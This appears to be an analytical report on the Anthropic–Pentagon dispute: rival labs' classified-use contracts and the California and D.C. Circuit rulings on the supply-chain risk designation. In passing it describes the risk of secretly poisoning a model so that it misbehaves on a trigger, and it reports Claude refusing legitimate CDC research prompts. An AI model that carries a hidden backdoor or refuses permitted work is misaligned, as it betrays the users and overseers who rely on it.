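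For example, an analyst might give a model a table of browsing records and say they belong to suspected foreign agents. If the table has no names or addresses, neither the model nor a classifier can easily tell whether the people are American. An OpenAI employee with a clearance could ask where the records came from, but would first have to notice the request among many others.

Amodei also argued in the memo that the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons was not "a real constraint" because Hegseth could legally change it unilaterally. That is a serious objection to OpenAI's weapons clause. His complaint about surveillance is partly out of date because he wrote it before OpenAI added the language on commercial data.

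OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It said other labs had weakened their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a fair criticism of Claude Gov, since Anthropic could not enforce its policy on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI may be better able to detect a forbidden use, so its claim to have stronger guardrails is plausible for monitoring. The claim is much less plausible for what the Pentagon may legally do, because OpenAI's contract forbids less than Anthropic's did.

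OpenAI's confidence about weapons also depends heavily on keeping its models in the cloud. It said fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device itself. Anthropic had rejected that reasoning in its own talks because a model in the cloud can send instructions to a drone.

Amodei also gave political reasons for the different treatment. He wrote that Anthropic had not donated to Trump or offered "dictator-style praise", whereas OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated. Brockman and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a political group supporting Trump. Politics may have made officials more willing to trust OpenAI, but OpenAI's acceptance of "all lawful purposes" is enough to explain why it could sign and Anthropic could not.

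After the memo leaked, Amodei apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not withdraw any particular criticism. The memo had called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch", and Nolan reports that this angered people who had sympathised with Anthropic. Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's two limits, and staff from OpenAI and Google later backed Anthropic in court.

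OpenAI opposed the supply-chain risk designation. It said it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI's explanation therefore connects its agreement to Anthropic's refusal. No one has documented such a connection for xAI's agreement.

### Google's agreement

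Google signed two months later, on terms that seem to give the Pentagon more freedom. On 28 April it confirmed that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and their targeting, "without appropriate human oversight and control".

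The last phrase could apply to both uses, in which case the clause allows mass surveillance as long as a person supervises it. "Should not" is also weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment. Another clause denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). An official in Michael's office confirmed to the newspaper that the agreement contained the "lawful use" language.

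Google agreed to adjust Gemini's safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps control of its models' safety settings (The Information, cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, complained that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Legal experts made much the same criticism, according to The Decoder.

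More than 600 Google employees had urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Their argument also applies to Anthropic's position, since a ban gives a supplier's staff little assurance if the supplier cannot check that it is followed.

Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. A company needs no contract clause to set this kind of limit, because it can decline to build a particular product and still sell the Pentagon a general model. But declining a project does not stop the Pentagon from using the general model for something similar later.

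### The agreements announced on 1 May

The eight companies in the War Department's announcement of 1 May were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department gave the same purpose for all of them, "lawful operational use" on classified networks, and mentioned no limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Oracle (2026) wrote "for lawful use" in its own announcement.

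The list makes the Pentagon's success look broader than it was. Nvidia is best known for chips, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds that host other companies' models. Warren pointed out that Reflection, an AI start-up, had not yet publicly released a model. Such companies may not have had to give up a restriction like Anthropic's when they agreed to lawful use.

OpenAI and SpaceX already had agreements covering military scenarios, and the new ones extended use to everyday operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). It is unclear whether the new agreements also changed the limits OpenAI had published. In September an OpenAI spokesman told Biddle that the signed agreement allowed "no use" of the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. That is stricter on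 weapons than the clause published in February. OpenAI may have obtained better terms since then, or the spokesman may have left out the exceptions.

### Which limits the Pentagon would accept

The table compares Anthropic's position when its talks collapsed with what is known of its rivals' terms for classified work.

| Supplier | Any lawful use? | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Who can enforce the limits | Is the text public? |
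|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (last known position) | No | No mass surveillance of Americans, including bulk analysis of commercial data | No fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic, through the contract; it could not see or block a use | Emails and drafts in court records |
| xAI | Yes, reportedly | Nothing public | Nothing public | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with commercial data | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | OpenAI, by ending the contract and, it says, through its own filters | Extracts only |
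| Google | Yes | "Should not" be a use without appropriate human oversight | The same, including target selection | Google has no veto and must adjust safety settings on request | Phrases quoted in the press |

The Pentagon accepted some limits. It let OpenAI and Google include language on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it apparently let OpenAI run technical safeguards. But each company had first agreed to all lawful uses, and the known limits on weapons either follow existing rules or let the Pentagon decide what oversight is appropriate. Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses even if the Pentagon considered them lawful and properly supervised.

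OpenAI's amendment on commercial data is the main exception. On a generous reading, it bars the Pentagon from doing something the Pentagon's own lawyers allow, so the Pentagon may have been more flexible about the law than Hegseth's public statements suggested. It may also have become more flexible after losing Claude, when it needed OpenAI's agreement to succeed. Two days after OpenAI published the amendment, Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei and thought they were "very close".

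In her July letter, Warren asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies "terms or narrower language" that it had not offered Anthropic in February. The Pentagon has not publicly answered. If it had offered Anthropic the wording it later gave OpenAI, Anthropic turned down a compromise that its closest rival accepted. Otherwise, the two companies' outcomes differed partly because the Pentagon treated them differently, and not only because of what each was willing to sign.

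## What the courts decided about the penalties

Hegseth's two letters of 3 March relied on different supply-chain risk laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. On 9 March it filed a complaint with the federal trial court in San Francisco and a petition with the D.C. Circuit in Washington, as Lawfare reported. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

### The two statutes

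The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets the head of an agency bar contracts with a supplier, as well as subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work.

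| | § 3252 (2010) | § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared act | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Steps | Consult procurement officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available; explain this to Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which may come later if the need is urgent; make the same written findings |
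| Court | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

The Pentagon's own regulations add a step to § 3252. The under secretary for intelligence must assess the risk before the secretary acts.

The 2010 law also restricts court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around that restriction. The restriction did not stop the case, and the government filed its entire record on the public docket.

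### Michael's memorandum of 2 March

The government's case rested on a four-page document that Michael completed on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also warned that Claude's behaviour might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

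He then said Anthropic's conduct had turned a manageable negotiation into a national security threat. He cited the company's contract terms, its supposed demand for an approval role, its executive's question about an operation, its use of the talks for publicity, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government narrowed its technical warning during the case. Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that it has no control over deployed models, and the government did not rebut this. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. According to the U.S. District Court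 for the Northern District of California, they conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model.

Anthropic could in principle poison a model, because a model might behave well in every test and badly when it encounters a particular trigger. But OpenAI, Google or xAI could do the same. The government therefore needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular, and it cited the company's behaviour during the dispute.

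### The March injunction

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she wrote that the case touched on "an important public debate" about the military's use of AI. She found nothing in the statute to support the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential adversary by disagreeing with the government (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026).

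The injunction restored the legal position from before the posts of 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still move to other suppliers by lawful means. On 2 April the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

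### Lin's findings on retaliation

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, which a judge can make when the parties don't genuinely dispute the important facts.

Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the penalties. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed them anyway.

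Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had counted its statements to the press as part of the risk. Hegseth had also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had prepared the legally required findings. Lin saw little explanation for this other than an attempt to make a public example of the company.

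The government replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin answered that the two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high security clearance and praised its product. She also reasoned that signing would not have spared Anthropic the penalties, because the government claimed to fear secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. This second argument is weak. Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February only if Anthropic rejected the clause, so signing would almost certainly have prevented it.

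The government has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. In those cases, courts apply a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) and weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations well. Lin held that the test did not apply because the penalties went far beyond ending a contract. Trump had barred Claude from every agency, including those with no national security role, and Hegseth had told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

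At the hearing before the judgment, according to Lawfare, Lin asked whether Hegseth's ban on contractors would fall outside the *Pickering* test. The government's lawyer said he could not give "a categorical answer". By then the government had stopped defending the ban and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin also said that Anthropic would have won even under the *Pickering* test.

### Due process and the missing evidence of sabotage

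The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected right. Damage to reputation triggers this requirement only if the person or company also loses some legal right, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". The Supreme Court applied it in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), where officials had publicly named people as excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol.

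Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both kinds of harm, because the government had labelled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which faulted the Pentagon for listing the company Hesai as a "Chinese military company" without first letting it respond.

Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought that Anthropic could readily have corrected Michael's mistake about its control over deployed models if the Pentagon had asked. She saw no emergency that justified not asking, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. Hegseth had also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with a danger so urgent that there was no time to exchange letters with Anthropic. The Pentagon could answer that it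 was at war and could not remove Claude any faster.

The California court found no "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly damage its product. The Pentagon had searched its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. The only risk document that predated the orders was a contractor's background report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the dangers Michael described. Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks, which would not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms.

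The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the explanation the law requires. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. He said reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulation.

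These faults, along with Michael's email of 4 March, helped persuade Lin that the stated reasons were a pretext.

### What the California judgment changed

According to Gellis and Masnick in *supply chain risk*, Lin set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction. She stressed that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The judgment therefore did not require anyone to restore Claude to classified networks, and it did not affect xAI's agreement.

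It mattered more for the rest of Anthropic's business. More than 100 corporate customers had told the company they were worried about the penalties. One partner had already replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the penalties returned, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The government did not rebut Anthropic's estimates.

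The government won some smaller points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for agencies that had taken no relevant action. On one claim, she ruled for several agencies, including NASA, that had taken only interim steps.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. His objection is a good reason to stop buying from such a supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude.

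### The Washington court's refusal of a stay

Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while the Washington case continued. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, mainly financial, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court describing this as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". The court weighed that harm against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

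The order gave little indication of who would eventually win. The judges left open what they called "novel and difficult questions" (quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, nevertheless called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness". Henderson joined the order but later sided with Anthropic.

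For the next few months Anthropic was subject to both courts' orders. MeriTalk explained that the company could not have Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

The judges heard arguments on 19 May. Katsas and Rao, both appointed by Trump, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

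### The September decision and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's reasons, as the opinion describes them, came largely from a memorandum by an under secretary. The under secretary was almost certainly Michael.

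Anthropic argued that the 2018 law requires ill intent because it protects against hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, the law applies based on Anthropic's actions, regardless of its motives.

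Suppose a company sells the Pentagon software that prevents drones from flying within a mile of a civilian airport, and discloses this limit in the manual. Under Lin's reading of the 2010 law, the company poses no supply-chain risk, because it has hidden nothing and means no harm. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, it has designed its product to disallow a use. Hegseth could probably exclude the company if he also found that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work.

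In her dissent, Henderson relied on the same rules of interpretation and on the law's history in Congress. She concluded that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

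The wording gives some support to each side. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests that Congress had enemies in mind. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and in 2018 it wrote "any person", although it had used "adversary" in the 2010 law. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe the threats it had in mind.

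The majority's reading could also affect other suppliers. OpenAI says it runs filters that can block forbidden uses of its models on the Pentagon's networks. These filters seem to "deny" a function more directly than Anthropic's contract terms, which the company could not enforce. OpenAI is in no danger while the Pentagon is happy with the arrangement, but under this reading its protection depends heavily on the secretary's goodwill. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a tool for coercing contractors.

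### Where the two courts disagree

| Issue | Lin (California) | Katsas and Rao (Washington) | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Control over a product that denies a use, whatever the motive | The statutes |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term | The facts |
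| Claude's built-in limits | No sign of a risk peculiar to Anthropic | Support for the exclusion | Both |
| Notice to Anthropic | Required beforehand | Prompt notice afterwards was enough | Both |
| Deference to the Pentagon | Owed, but the record must support the finding | Greater when the issue is national security | The judges' approach |

The courts disagreed most directly about motive. Both accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the penalties harmed the company. In a passage quoted by Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon still gave it a contract in 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January, and acted only when the company refused the clause. He discounted Hegseth's insults, writing that such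 rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official action is lawful. Henderson did not reach the First Amendment question, because she had already concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion.

Lin's argument about timing supports the opposite conclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions for two years, and it imposed the penalties the day after Amodei's public statement.

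The timing cannot settle the matter, because the Pentagon had long tolerated both Anthropic's opinions and its contract terms, and Anthropic's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum is better evidence for Katsas's view, since it made the designation depend on the clause, while Lin's view finds better support in Michael's memorandum, where he expressly treated hostile statements to the press as increasing the risk.

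The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's refusal of the clause triggered the penalties and that anger at its public stand made them harsher. If the motives were mixed, it matters who has the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech, while Katsas's statement of the test required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

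The two courts were also reviewing different actions. Katsas had to consider only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin had to consider the order to every agency and the ban on contractors' private dealings. A disagreement over one clause explains the exclusion fairly well, but not the other two actions. This difference reduces the conflict between the rulings but doesn't remove it, because the courts reached opposite conclusions about Hegseth's reasons even though he made the § 3252 designation and the § 4713 determination on the same day, as part of the same dispute.

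### The incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This was probably one of the refusals that the D.C. Circuit held against Anthropic.

Lin did not describe the prompts in the judgment, but people who study dangerous diseases may well ask questions that resemble requests for help with a biological weapon. An email between Anthropic and the Pentagon described the problem as "now almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

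The incident supports one part of Katsas's reasoning. A limit that Anthropic added for good reasons got in the way of legitimate government work, and a commander would not want to discover such a limit during an operation. The incident is much weaker evidence for excluding Anthropic from the Pentagon, because the military used Claude Gov, the two restrictions in dispute were contract terms, and other companies also train their models to refuse some requests.

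The disagreement comes partly from differences between the statutes. If "manipulate" includes well-meant limits, an innocent refusal can count as evidence of risk under § 4713, whereas under § 3252, as Lin read it, the same refusal is almost no evidence of risk without some sign of hostility.

### Notice and deference

The 2018 law expressly lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, and the majority accepted that the Pentagon had done so lawfully. It held that Anthropic received prompt notice, with reasons, and then a fair chance to contest the exclusion. The 2010 law gives the supplier no comparable procedure, so Lin relied on the Constitution. But the Fifth Amendment applies to both laws. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether there was a real emergency in early March.

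Both courts said that judges owe the Pentagon deference on national security. According to CCIA, the D.C. Circuit majority called for "more deference" on questions involving national security assessments. The court concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Judge Lin wrote that the § 3252 designation would fail even with the greatest possible deference, because the record contained no evidence that Anthropic might sabotage anything.

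Judges are badly placed to estimate how often a model will refuse an order in combat, so deferring to the government's prediction is easier to defend than deferring to its claim that Anthropic can switch Claude off remotely. Judges can readily check that claim, and the government has stopped arguing it.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either before the same three judges or en banc (before the full court). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses the majority of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's judgment and earlier rulings. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC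 Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Anthropic's chances may be better than usual. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Morse expects the full court to rehear Anthropic's case too. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

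Until it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's dealings with other agencies, and contractors' use of Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. It is unclear whether the government has appealed that judgment. If the full D.C. Circuit takes the Washington case, it would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders. Even then, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.
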